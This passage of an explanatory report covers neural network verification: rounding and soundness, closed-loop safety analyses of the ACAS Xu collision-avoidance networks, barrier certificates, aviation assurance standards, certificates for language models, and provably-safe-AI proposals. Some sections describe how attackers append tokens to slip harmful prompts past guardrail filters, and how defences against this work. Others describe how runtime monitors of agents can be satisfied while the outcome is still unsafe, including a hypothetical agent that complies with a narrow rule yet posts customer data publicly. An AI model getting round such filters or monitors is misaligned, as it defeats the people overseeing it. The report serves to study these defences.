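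The checker must also interpret the specification the way the user meant it. Until 2026, the competition's specification language had no precisely defined syntax. Each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers differed in small ways. The new version, VNN-LIB 2.0, has a formal grammar and comes with ready-made parsers that can be used from several programming languages.

### Making the device match the proof

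Even a checked proof usually assumes exact arithmetic. To extend it to a product, an engineer can make the device always use the same precision, rounding and order of operations. A verifier that follows this arithmetic step by step is then practically sound. Szász and colleagues think that practical verifiers will need strong assumptions of this kind. But a new processor, a library update or a different number of pictures per run can change the order of operations, and the engineer then has to verify the network again.

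Fixed-point arithmetic avoids much of this trouble. It stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed unit, such as 1/1,024. Adding whole multiples is exact, so the order of additions doesn't matter unless a total becomes too large to store. The program still rounds when it multiplies or converts numbers, but the error has a known limit that a verifier can account for. But converting an existing network to fixed-point arithmetic changes its weights, so the verifier has to analyse the converted version.

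A verifier can also allow for every order of addition without finding the worst one. Rounding changes the result of a single-precision addition by at most one part in 2²⁴, so adding n numbers in any order gives an error of at most about n/2²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. For 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴, this allowance is about 8, which covers the device's answer of 0. For an ordinary neuron that adds 1,000 products whose absolute values sum to 10, it is about 0.0006. Allowances grow through the layers, so this approach would lose some certificates with small margins. It also fails if the device uses lower precision than the verifier assumed or replaces plain addition with a shortcut.

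## From a property of the network to the safety of the system

A device can run exactly the network that the verifier analysed and still steer one aircraft into another. Whether two aircraft stay apart depends on how they move, what the other pilot does and what advice the network gives a second later, and a proof about a single output covers none of this. ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose prototype networks Reluplex analysed in 2017, is the most cited example of a verified network. It shows how much the difference between a verified network and a safe system matters.

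### Forty-five networks in place of a table

The designers of ACAS Xu modelled encounters between two aircraft as a decision problem with uncertain outcomes and used a computer to work out the best advice for each situation in advance. The resulting table took more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns that it might not fit in certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

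Seven quantities describe an encounter. Each network takes five of them as inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The other two, the previous advice (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine possible values), determine which network runs. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", a weak turn to the left or right at 1.5° per second, and a strong turn to the left or right at 3° per second. The system selects the advice with the lowest score.

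Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, and six held on every network they checked. One of the six is that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Reluplex proved this for 42 networks.

Under another property, if the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network should repeat that advice or output "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input for which the network violates this property and its output differs from the table's. Simulations had shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

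A network can violate a property without being at fault. On 35 of 36 networks, "clear of conflict" could get the worst score even though the intruder was distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues report that this turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

All ten properties concern a single run of a single network. Proving such a property can mean little for safety, as the one about an intruder straight ahead shows. It covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft and 960 for the intruder. They approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, the strongest turn moves the aircraft sideways by less than 30 feet. If both are at the same height, they will pass within 500 feet of each other whatever the network advises.

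To prevent the encounter, the system has to give good advice much earlier and keep giving it. Katz and colleagues left the question of whether following the advice avoids collisions to future work.

### Near-collisions in the closed loop

Five years later, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) studied the closed loop, meaning the networks together with the aircraft they steer. It assumed that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows every piece of advice immediately and exactly. A safe system should at least be able to handle these easy conditions.

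Their method works backwards from the accident:

1. Round positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network receives them, so that it has a finite number of possible inputs.
2. Divide all near-collisions into small sets of states. A near-collision means that the aircraft have no vertical separation and are less than 500 feet apart horizontally.
3. For each set and each piece of advice, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. Run the networks on the grid cells there, and keep the cells in which they would have given that advice.
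4. Repeat step 3 from the remaining cells. If the search reaches a distance of more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles), where the system is not yet active, it has found a path from normal flight to a near-collision. If every path dies out first, the rounded system is safe.

The program only runs the networks and never has to compute bounds on their neurons, so the networks' size and design hardly matter. The method is limited to networks with few inputs because the number of grid cells grows with the number of inputs.

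With a coarse grid, step 2 produced about 1.27 million sets. The search usually found a path to a near-collision within a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed the paths on the original networks, without rounding, and near-collisions occurred there too.

In one case, the system orders a turn as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. A longer range might fix this. In a more worrying case, the intruder approaches from behind, and the aircraft is already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turns it back. Developers usually judge such systems by how much they reduce near-collisions over many simulated encounters. A system can do well on that measure and still cause some near-collisions that would not have happened without it.

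In a third case, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision. The switch happens as the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, where the angle giving its direction jumps from −π to π. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause. A norm-ball certificate would not reveal the problem, because angles of 3.14 and −3.14 are less than a fifth of a degree apart in reality but at opposite ends of the input range, so no small ball contains both.

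Random simulation finds some of these failures, but not the full range. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near-collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal height, mostly with a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. In 150 million such encounters, the fastest aircraft in a near-collision was flying at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a case at 882.

The search can also prove safety. When Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, roughly the speed of sound, no path to a near-collision remained. At 964 feet per second, just below that range, the original networks failed again. The rounded system is also safe when the aircraft flies at exactly 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, but a proof for one pair of speeds does not cover others.

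These proofs apply only to the rounded system, so a manufacturer would have to build the rounding into the product. They also cover near-collisions only at one-second intervals, while two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 feet per second cross the whole danger zone in less than half a second. Bak and Tran note that standard methods could extend the analysis to the moments in between.

### Prototypes, and a table that corrects the network

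The 45 networks appear to have remained research prototypes. Katz and colleagues described them as a potential replacement for the table, and *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was exploring a neural version. ACAS Xu has had an industry performance standard since December 2020, but researchers working on neural versions still treat the table as the specification a network must match. This does not rule out a test flight, but it gives no reason to think that aircraft in service have relied on the networks.

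In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (August 2026), Christensen, Stefani and colleagues propose a way to make a network match the table. They train networks on every grid point of the table, run them on the same points and store the correct advice wherever a network is wrong. In use, the system rounds each situation to the nearest grid point and runs the network only if it finds no stored correction for that point. The combined system therefore agrees with the table at every grid point, however bad the network is, although a worse network needs more corrections.

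Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for two simplified open-source systems inspired by ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. One advises horizontal turns and the other advises climbs and descents. The networks were right at 99.65% of the horizontal grid points and 97.77% of the vertical ones. With the corrections, the horizontal system takes up 4.8 mebibytes (MiB, about a million bytes each) and the vertical system takes up 223 MiB. They compare these sizes with the 4,096 MiB that a system based on the full ACAS Xu table would need.

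The paper demonstrates the guarantee, but the comparison is misleading because the simplified systems have far fewer grid points. The horizontal system has about 2.15 million, so a plain list with one byte of advice per point would give the same answers in about 2 MiB, less than half the size of the safety net. For the vertical system, such a list would take about 35 MiB. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would shrink the vertical safety net to 20 MiB, making it smaller than the list, but they warn that their sizes are not estimates for a real product.

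An earlier safety net, which Christensen and colleagues credit to Mathieu Damour and others, used verifiers. It divided the possible situations, at fixed speeds, into 304,000 boxes. A fast program based on linear relaxation checked whether the network agreed with the table throughout each box, and slower complete programs checked the boxes it could not decide. Any box still without a proof went into the stored table. This guarantee also covers situations between grid points. It is a good use for an incomplete verifier, since a missing proof increases memory use without reducing safety.

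Both designs guarantee agreement with the table. Whether the table's advice prevents collisions depends on the flight model its designers used to compute it, including their assumptions about how intruder aircraft behave.

### Following every possible path

To prove something about the loop itself, one can calculate every state it could reach. The usual method starts from a set of possible states, bounds the controller's outputs for that set, uses the equations of motion to bound the states one step later, and repeats. If none of the resulting sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the number of steps calculated.

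CORA, a program from the Technical University of Munich, can do this as well as analyse single networks. In *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, a report by Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), CORA's developers give the example of a car that has to keep a safe distance for a certain time. They explain that the competition considers only the network's outputs.

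The bounds at each step include some states that the system cannot reach, and the next step starts from all the states within those bounds. If each step widened the bounds by 10%, they would be more than 100 times too wide after 50 steps. Forward methods therefore work best from small sets of starting states. According to Bak and Tran, earlier closed-loop analyses of the same ACAS Xu networks covered only specific scenarios of this kind.

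Here, the equations of motion must correctly describe how the vehicle responds to commands and how everyone else may move. The model in Bak and Tran's study excludes turning intruders, so even a complete proof would not cover them.

### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

A barrier certificate removes the need to follow paths step by step. Its designer looks for a function B that assigns a number to every state x and meets three conditions:

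1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every state in which the system may start.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
3. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x⁺) ≤ 0, where x⁺ is the state one step later.

The system starts at or below zero and no step takes it above zero, so it never reaches an unsafe state, however long it runs.

For example, suppose a car approaches an obstacle at speed v from a distance d, and its brakes can reduce its speed by a metres per second every second. It needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so one can choose

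B = v²/(2a) − d.

During full braking, the stopping distance shrinks exactly as fast as the remaining distance, so B stays constant. A controller that brakes fully before B rises above zero therefore always stops the car in time. With a = 8, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop. If a wet road halves the braking to a = 4, the car needs 50 metres, and if it starts braking 25 metres away, it hits the obstacle at about 14 metres per second. The proof is still correct, but it assumes a = 8, which is false on the wet road.

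In a neural barrier certificate, B is a network, and the controller usually is too. Researchers train B to meet the three conditions, then use a verifier to prove that it does. The third condition concerns only one step, so a program built to check a network's outputs can prove a guarantee that holds for unlimited time.

The 2026 competition described by Ladner and colleagues includes a set of control problems of this kind, called cersyve. The state of each system has only two to six dimensions, but the conditions must hold over a whole region of states, whereas a robustness certificate covers only a small ball around one input. Dividing each dimension into 100 steps gives 10,000 cells for two dimensions and a trillion for six. Verifiers don't have to check every cell, but the difficulty tends to grow similarly.

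A Lyapunov certificate proves that a system settles at a target state, for example that a drone returns to hovering after a gust of wind. It uses a function V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and smaller after every step, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. Because V never rises, a system that starts with V below some level stays below it. The certificate therefore proves safety if no unsafe state has V below that level. Close to the target, V falls by so little that a verifier may be unable to confirm the decrease. Researchers then often exclude a small region around the target and prove only that the system reaches that region.

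Both kinds of certificate depend on a model of how the system moves, including its mass, its friction and the delay between a command and the response. Designers can allow for errors in the model by requiring the conditions to hold under every disturbance up to a stated size. The proof then applies to the real system only if real disturbances stay within that size.

### Controllers that steer by camera

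These methods assume that the controller receives the state as a few numbers, but a controller with a camera receives a picture. Two numbers, the distance from the centre line and the angle to it, may be enough to describe where an aircraft is on a taxiway, but no equation gives every pixel its camera will record there.

A generative model can represent the camera, as one represented fog earlier. Its inputs are the aircraft's position and a few numbers for conditions such as light or tyre marks. The model and the controller together form a single network that turns these inputs into a steering command, so a verifier can track the aircraft from step to step, as it would for a system without a camera.

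The proof now depends on two models being correct, one of the aircraft's motion and one of its camera. As with fog, the proof covers a real picture only if the generator can produce that picture or one that leads to the same steering. A generator trained on dry tarmac may produce no puddles or reflections, in which case the proof would not cover a wet taxiway, even if the controller and the equations of motion were unchanged.

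### What aviation authorities ask for

Aviation engineers start from the functions an aircraft must perform, work out what happens if each one fails, and limit how often it may fail. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) gives the example of flight control, which may fail at most once in a billion hours. The analysis also determines how strictly engineers must develop and check the software.

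Conventional software can meet such requirements partly because engineers can trace each piece of code to the requirement it serves. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE, points out that they cannot do this with a network's weights. Regulators therefore want additional evidence about the data, the training and the finished network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this learning assurance.

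EASA sets out its expectations in a concept paper, which is guidance and not yet a binding rule. As Christensen and colleagues summarise the 2024 edition, an applicant must quantify how well the network's performance carries over to new data, check the network against written requirements, and show that it behaves stably and robustly in all the conditions for which it was designed, including rare ones. EASA (2026) proposed a new edition in June that adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and more advanced automation. The consultation ended in August.

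Christensen and colleagues argue that a safety net meets several of EASA's objectives by design. Because the net makes no errors on the grid, its developers need no statistical estimate of its performance on new grid points. This is their reading, not an approval by EASA. The argument depends on treating the table as the requirement, which works for ACAS Xu because a complete table exists. No such table exists for recognising a runway.

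EASA has also studied formal methods, the mathematical proof techniques that include neural network verification. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a report it published in April 2023 with the American aircraft systems maker Collins Aerospace, concludes that formal methods can help assess whether a network is stable, robust and consistent with its intended behaviour. The report recommends no particular method or tool and describes its purpose as showing what is possible in theory.

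Collins applied the methods to a network that estimates the remaining useful life of an aircraft part, and the verification competition includes a Collins problem set on the same task. A robustness property might require that a small error in a sensor reading change the estimate only slightly. A property about intended behaviour might require that signs of greater wear never increase the estimate. A network could meet both requirements and still overestimate the life of every part by 1,000 hours, an error that only data from real parts can rule out.

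### A standard still in draft

SAE International and EUROCAE have been working on a joint standard for machine learning in aviation (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE) since 2019. In August 2025 they were working through about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. At the start of December 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027.

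The first edition is deliberately narrow. According to the 2025 presentation, it covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It applies only up to assurance level C, on a scale that runs from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those whose failure has no effect on safety. Applicants must first analyse the hazards of the whole system, and if the required level is A or B, they cannot use the standard. Christensen and colleagues warn that wrong collision-avoidance advice could be catastrophic, so a system like ACAS Xu may well fall outside the standard.

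The first edition also leaves out information security, for which a separate report is still in draft. This omission matters because researchers developed many robustness certificates to defend against attackers. An applicant could use the same proof as evidence that ordinary sensor errors do not change an answer, but would have to show separately that the system is secure against attackers.

### Robustness as one piece of the evidence

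In an aviation safety case, a robustness certificate would naturally be used to show that a measurement error of a stated size does not change the network's output. EASA (2026), in a paper for a September conference of civil aviation authorities, lists robustness testing as one part of AI assurance. The other parts include clear requirements, representative data, control over changes to the system, performance monitoring and a link to the aircraft's safety assessment. EASA also asks whether people can realistically do what the design requires of them, and warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

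Low robustness at an input is not necessarily a fault. Katz and colleagues tested five arbitrary ACAS Xu inputs, and for two of them a change of 0.05 was enough to alter the advice. A system that sometimes advises a left turn and sometimes a right one has to switch somewhere, and no robustness certificate can cover inputs right at the switch. Only a closed-loop analysis or a flight test can show whether the switch is dangerous, because that depends on what the aircraft does next.

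A proof also has to fit into a calculation of how often the system will fail. If a closed-loop proof assumes that intruders fly straight, but one in a hundred turns, the proof rules out near-collisions in 99% of encounters and does not cover the other 1%. That gap is far too large for a target of one failure in a billion hours, so simulations and flight tests with turning intruders have to cover it.

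Certificates from randomized smoothing can also be false. With the usual failure probability of 0.001 per input, a system that computes a new certificate every second could get an average of 3.6 false ones an hour. Not every false certificate leads to an accident, and the engineer needs separate evidence of how many do.

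## Certificates for language models and proposals for provably safe AI

A norm ball works for pictures because a small change to every pixel usually doesn't change what the picture shows. Text has no comparable measure. Changing "now" to "not" replaces one letter and can reverse a sentence's meaning, while two sentences with the same meaning may share no words. Anyone who wants a certificate for a language model first has to decide which texts it should cover and how to specify them.

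OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or parts of words), so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that only runs the model would, in the worst case, have to try every text up to a chosen length. Practical proofs therefore need a set of texts with some structure, such as all texts that match a pattern.

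A list of permitted synonyms gives one such set. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five synonyms, the sentence has 6²⁰ versions, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. A verifier can cover them all at once by bounding the numbers that represent the six possible words at each position. The proof holds for every combination of synonyms, but not for a reordered sentence with the same meaning.

### A box around sample paraphrases

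The safeNLP problems in the verification competition are meant to cover freer rewording. Ladner and colleagues describe two classifiers, one for questions about whether a chatbot is human and one for medical queries. The first has a legal motive, since EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when a user asks. The proposers build each specification as follows:

1. Take a sentence that the classifier should recognise, such as "Am I talking to a robot?"
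2. Generate variants with the same meaning by changing characters and words, and by having a language model rephrase the sentence.
3. Convert each variant into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a sentence. A separate network, Sentence-BERT, does this, and the classifier receives 30 numbers.
4. Find the lowest and highest value of each number among the variants. These limits form a box in 30 dimensions.
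5. Ask a verifier to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

Each classifier has about 4,200 parameters, with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons and two outputs. The two best programs in 2026 settled all 1,080 problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples.

A proof covers a new paraphrase only if its embedding falls inside the box, and many will not. Suppose the box comes from 100 variants, and the same program generates one more. For each of the 30 numbers, the new variant has a 2 in 101 chance of being the lowest or highest so far, which puts it outside the box. If the numbers vary independently, the new variant falls inside the box with probability (99/101)³⁰, or 55%. Raising this to 99% would take about 6,000 variants. The numbers in a real embedding are not independent, so the true probability may be higher, but a user may also phrase the question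 in a way the program never would.

A counterexample is equally hard to interpret, because it is a list of 30 numbers that may not be the embedding of any sentence. A classifier could therefore fail verification on a box and still correctly classify every sentence whose embedding lies in it.

*NLP Verification* (2024), the paper behind the benchmark, calls this mismatch between sentences and regions of numbers the embedding gap. It proposes measuring the gap by generating more variants and checking how well the verified regions cover them. A larger box covers more variants but is harder to verify and may include sentences with a different meaning. The proof also starts from the embedding, so it doesn't cover Sentence-BERT, which is far larger than the classifier and could give an important sentence a misleading embedding.

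### Filters for harmful prompts

Companies often put a guardrail classifier in front of a language model to block harmful requests. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three such classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and applied the box method to them. They ran 10,000 toxic texts through each classifier and recorded the activations from which its last step computes a score. They drew boxes around these activations and checked whether the classifier would flag every point inside.

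The last step multiplies each activation by a weight wᵢ and adds the results and a constant b. If activation i lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, the lowest score in the box is

z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

This is interval arithmetic for a single neuron, which is exact in this case. It takes almost no computation even for Llama, because the proof leaves out nearly all of the model's eight billion parameters.

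Every box contained a point that the classifier would let through. This can happen even if the classifier makes no errors on real text. Suppose two harmful prompts have the activations (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the score is x1 + x2 − 1. Both prompts score +1 and are flagged, but the box around them also contains (0, 0), which scores −1 and is let through. Kezins and colleagues rotated their boxes to fit the data more tightly, which would remove this corner, but a box in thousands of dimensions has many others. They call the points they found "safety holes" but acknowledge that they cannot turn such a point back into a prompt. The result shows that these classifiers lack the guarantee, but not that anyone can write a prompt that exploits a hole.

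The boxes also miss much of what they are supposed to describe. For Llama, a box built from 9,900 harmful texts contained only 23% of 100 new ones, compared with 83% for the smallest GPT-2. Kezins and colleagues suggest that the larger model spreads its representations of harm more widely, but the number of dimensions may explain much of the difference. By the calculation used for safeNLP, a box built from 9,900 samples should contain 86% of new texts in GPT-2's 768 dimensions and 44% in Llama's 4,096.

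Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the activations and calculated how much of each distribution the classifier would flag. They report certified coverage of 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT at the threshold that best balanced missed texts against false alarms. These figures apply to prompts drawn from the fitted distribution, but an attacker has no reason to draw prompts from it.

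Erase-and-check, a method from 2023, avoids embeddings. It addresses attackers who append tokens to a harmful request so that a filter no longer flags it as harmful. If the attacker can add at most 20 tokens, the method runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these 21 versions. One of them is the original request, so if the filter flags that request alone, the method will also reject it with any ending of up to 20 tokens. The guaranteed detection rate is therefore the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful requests.

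The argument is sound for any filter, much as PatchCleanser's is for any image classifier. The method raises more false alarms, because a harmless prompt has to pass 21 checks instead of one. The number of checks also depends on where the attacker may add tokens. If 20 tokens could be scattered anywhere in a 100-token prompt, there would be about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to remove them. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the request, because removing tokens can't recover the original.

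SmoothLLM, from the same year, resembles randomized smoothing. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, runs the language model on all of them and follows the majority. Its guarantee assumes that an attack stops working once a certain number of its characters have changed. If the attack has an 80% chance of failing on each altered copy, it fails on a majority of 11 copies 98.8% of the time. If that chance is only 40%, it fails on a majority 25% of the time.

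The Gaussian smoothing theorem holds for any base network, while SmoothLLM's guarantee depends on how a particular model responds to a particular attack. It assumes that changing a few characters makes the attack fail. This is plausible for gibberish strings found by a search, which tend to be fragile, but a persuasive request in ordinary English can still work with a few typos.

### How large a transformer verifiers can handle

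A certificate for a language model itself has to track the input through the model's attention layers. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) name the dot products in these layers as a main difficulty, because they multiply uncertain numbers by each other rather than by fixed weights, as an ordinary layer does.

For example, let one factor be 1 + a and the other 1 − a, where a is between −0.5 and 0.5. Their product is 1 − a², which lies between 0.75 and 1. Interval arithmetic treats the factors as unrelated and gives limits of 0.25 and 2.25. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid this loss of precision by storing each value as a polynomial in shared unknowns such as a, which preserves the link between the factors when they are multiplied.

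They also use the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose the first of three weights lies between 0.5 and 0.7, the second between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third between 0.2 and 0.4. These limits alone would allow the second weight to be as large as the first. But the third takes at least 0.2 of the total, so if the first is 0.5, the second is at most 0.3. The first weight is therefore always the largest, by at least 0.2.

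With these techniques, Zhang and colleagues certified next-token predictions of the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. At a radius of 0.002, they proved for 45 of 50 inputs that the predicted token would stay ahead of the 19 next most likely tokens, and for 20 of 50 that it would stay ahead of every other token in the vocabulary. For a version with 355 million parameters, they tried to certify only which token receives the most attention in one early layer. This succeeded in 41% of cases and took about 45 minutes per input.

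The radius applies to embeddings. Zhang and colleagues calculate that radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3% to 7% of the distance to a token's nearest replacement, so the certified ball contains no text other than the original. The certificate protects against someone who can alter the embeddings directly, but not against a user who types a different word. Each certificate also covers only one token. At about 18 seconds per token, certifying a 200-token reply would take about an hour.

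Zhang and colleagues call all their certificates sound, but those for several layers depend on an approximation error that they estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor. They found no counterexamples in 450 tests of inputs and radii, which is reassuring but does not prove that the certificates are sound. They also describe an analytical limit on the error that would make the certificates strictly sound but would loosen the bounds.

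Other groups are adapting verifiers to language models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses CORA, which encloses the output of each layer in a zonotope, a set described by a centre and a list of directions in which it extends. In September 2026, Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen released *ZonoGPT*, which aims to represent sets of values in a way that suits large GPT models. Lipschitz limits are less promising because, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues, they prevent the sharp changes of attention that a model needs to follow precise rules.

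### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Some researchers propose to prove the safety of an advanced AI without analysing its parameters. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that people should give powerful AI systems access to critical machines only where a proof shows that the result will meet stated safety requirements. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple and others (2024), gives the general form of such a guarantee. It has three parts:

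- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes in terms of that model
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes

The closed-loop proofs for vehicles have the same structure, with equations of motion as the world model. The proposal extends this structure to systems whose surroundings include people, laboratories and the internet. The British research agency ARIA began Safeguarded AI, a programme on this approach, in 2024.

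In one version, a gatekeeper stands between the AI and the machines it controls. The AI submits an action with a proof that the action meets the specification, and the gatekeeper carries out the action only if the proof is valid. Checking a proof is routine even when finding it is very hard, so the gatekeeper can be a small program that people verify thoroughly. Because the gatekeeper rejects false proofs, the AI can be any size and need not be trustworthy.

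Monitors that inspect an AI agent's actions before they take effect are already in use, although most enforce simple rules instead of requiring proofs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that such runtime monitoring was the only approach with demonstrated use in production. The guarantees that monitoring provides cover one or a few steps.

A series of safe actions can still have an unsafe result. The survey describes a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which blocking most of the unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion of the task. If an agent cancels a customer's old booking and the monitor then blocks the new one, for instance, the customer is left with no booking even though the monitor worked as designed. To prevent this, the specification has to cover the whole transaction, which requires a model of everything the transaction affects.

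### Objections and replies

Zac Hatfield-Dodds challenges these proposals in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used software testing tool. He supports formal verification as one method among several but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

His first complaint is that nobody can reason formally about the parameters of a useful model, since even a few billion are far more than the tools can handle. The results for GPT-2 support this. He adds that proofs that treat floating-point numbers as real numbers are irrelevant. That goes too far, because rounding errors in an ordinary network are usually much smaller than the margin, and a verifier can allow for them. Supporters of the gatekeeper largely accept his point about size, but reply that their proposal requires a proof about each action, so the number of parameters does not matter.

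Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, because someone now has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather ask directly what could go wrong and why. Andrew Dickson raised a related objection in 2024, that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything close to a complete set of symbolic rules from which a proof could start.

Supporters answer that the basic laws of physics are known well enough for everyday purposes, and that engineers in every field already rely on simplified models. Chip designers, for instance, follow design rules that strongly assure them a chip will work as intended. The second argument is stronger, because knowing the basic laws does not help much if nobody can calculate their consequences for a cell or a city, and engineers' simplified models rest largely on measurement. But design rules work for chips because designers control the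 materials and layout, and can reject any design their model does not cover. An AI that advises patients or negotiates contracts deals with people, whose behavior nobody has designed to fit a model.

The dispute over DNA synthesis machines shows how much the difficulty of a safety proof depends on the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested that these machines should work only under formally verified safety requirements. Hatfield-Dodds takes this to mean proving that a given piece of DNA is harmless to humans, which he says would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

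The reply is that a board of biosafety experts would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make anything else. Engineers could plausibly prove that today. But the proof would then establish that the DNA is on the list, not that it is safe, and whether the list is safe depends on the experts' judgement. They would also have to consider what someone could build by joining permitted sequences together. The machine would be useful against an AI that tries to order a known pathogen, but it would refuse every new sequence until the board had approved it.

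Tegmark and others also suggest using AI as a tool that solves formally stated problems and has no goals of its own. Hatfield-Dodds considers this unstable, because a user can ask the tool for the best next action, carry it out and ask again. Supporters respond that the gatekeepers would still stop harmful actions at the machines they protect. However, an AI with access to unprotected equipment could still cause harm. Some supporters therefore want governments to control the computers that run powerful AI, which becomes harder as capable models run on smaller machines.

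### When proofs become cheap

The long-standing practical objection that formal proofs take too much skilled labour was greatly weakened by events in 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

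A reader can trust the result without reading all 17 million lines, but has to trust the checking program and confirm that the final theorem states the Riemann hypothesis. The gatekeeper needs this division of labour.

The same approach works for software whose purpose is easy to define. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) describes AI agents that prove properties of GPU programs written by language models. The proofs cover single-precision arithmetic, so they address part of the rounding problem that affects neural network verifiers. They also exposed errors that conventional tests had missed. The guarantees hold only under stated conditions on the inputs, and they leave functions such as the exponential unspecified. Within those limits, such a proof supports a strong claim because the intended result is itself a mathematical function.

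It is less clear that AI provers will make large neural networks easy to verify. A proof about all prime numbers can be short because primes follow rules that mathematicians can use. A large trained network has billions of parameters and few known rules. Since verification is NP-complete, some true guarantees may have no short proof for even a better prover to find. A particular network may still follow rules that an AI could discover. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that used rules of this kind, worked out by hand, to prove facts about a small transformer that finds the largest of several numbers.

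The objection about specifications still mostly holds. There is no statement of "this plan will not harm anyone" comparable to the Riemann hypothesis, which takes a few lines to state and has had an agreed meaning among mathematicians for more than a century. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that when programs translate ordinary language into formal rules, the rules usually have correct syntax but often the wrong meaning.

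A company might want an agent never to send customer data to outsiders, but write a formal rule that only forbids emails to outside addresses. The agent could comply with the rule and still post the data on a public web page. A better prover would find a proof of compliance sooner, but it wouldn't prevent the leak.

AI can help to write and test specifications too. *Towards Automated Formal Verification of zkEVMs Using LLM-Guided Constraint Synthesis* (2026) uses a language model to turn blockchain software into formal models, then feeds error messages and counterexamples back to it so that it can correct them. The paper warns that a formal model with a missing branch can be "semantically unsound", so a language model's output guarantees nothing by itself. Researchers can at least compare a formal model of blockchain software with the original code. They would have to compare a formal rule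 about harm with what people want, which people may discover only when they see an action that the rule allowed.

World models are affected even less, because their accuracy has to be measured. An AI could write the earlier proof about the braking car in an instant and check it in Lean, and the car would still hit the obstacle on a wet road. AI may well improve the model by analysing data from wet roads, but the evidence that the new model is accurate would come from the data, not the proof.

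## How the gap is reported, and how to word a claim that matches the proof

A proof that depends on an assumption misleads nobody if its publishers state the assumption next to the result. But most people who rely on a certificate never read the theorem. They read an abstract, an introduction or a brochure, and have to work out from a sentence or two what the theorem proves.

The table below compares the danger that researchers describe at the start of a publication with the property they prove. Most of the works appeared in earlier sections. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) is new here and compares several methods of training networks that are easy to certify. Konstantin Kaulen also trained the six networks in the competition's table. The sample consists of influential or recent work, and three rows come from a single competition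 report, so it illustrates the gap but cannot show how often researchers leave it unstated.

| Source | Danger described | Property and radius | What the researchers write about the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
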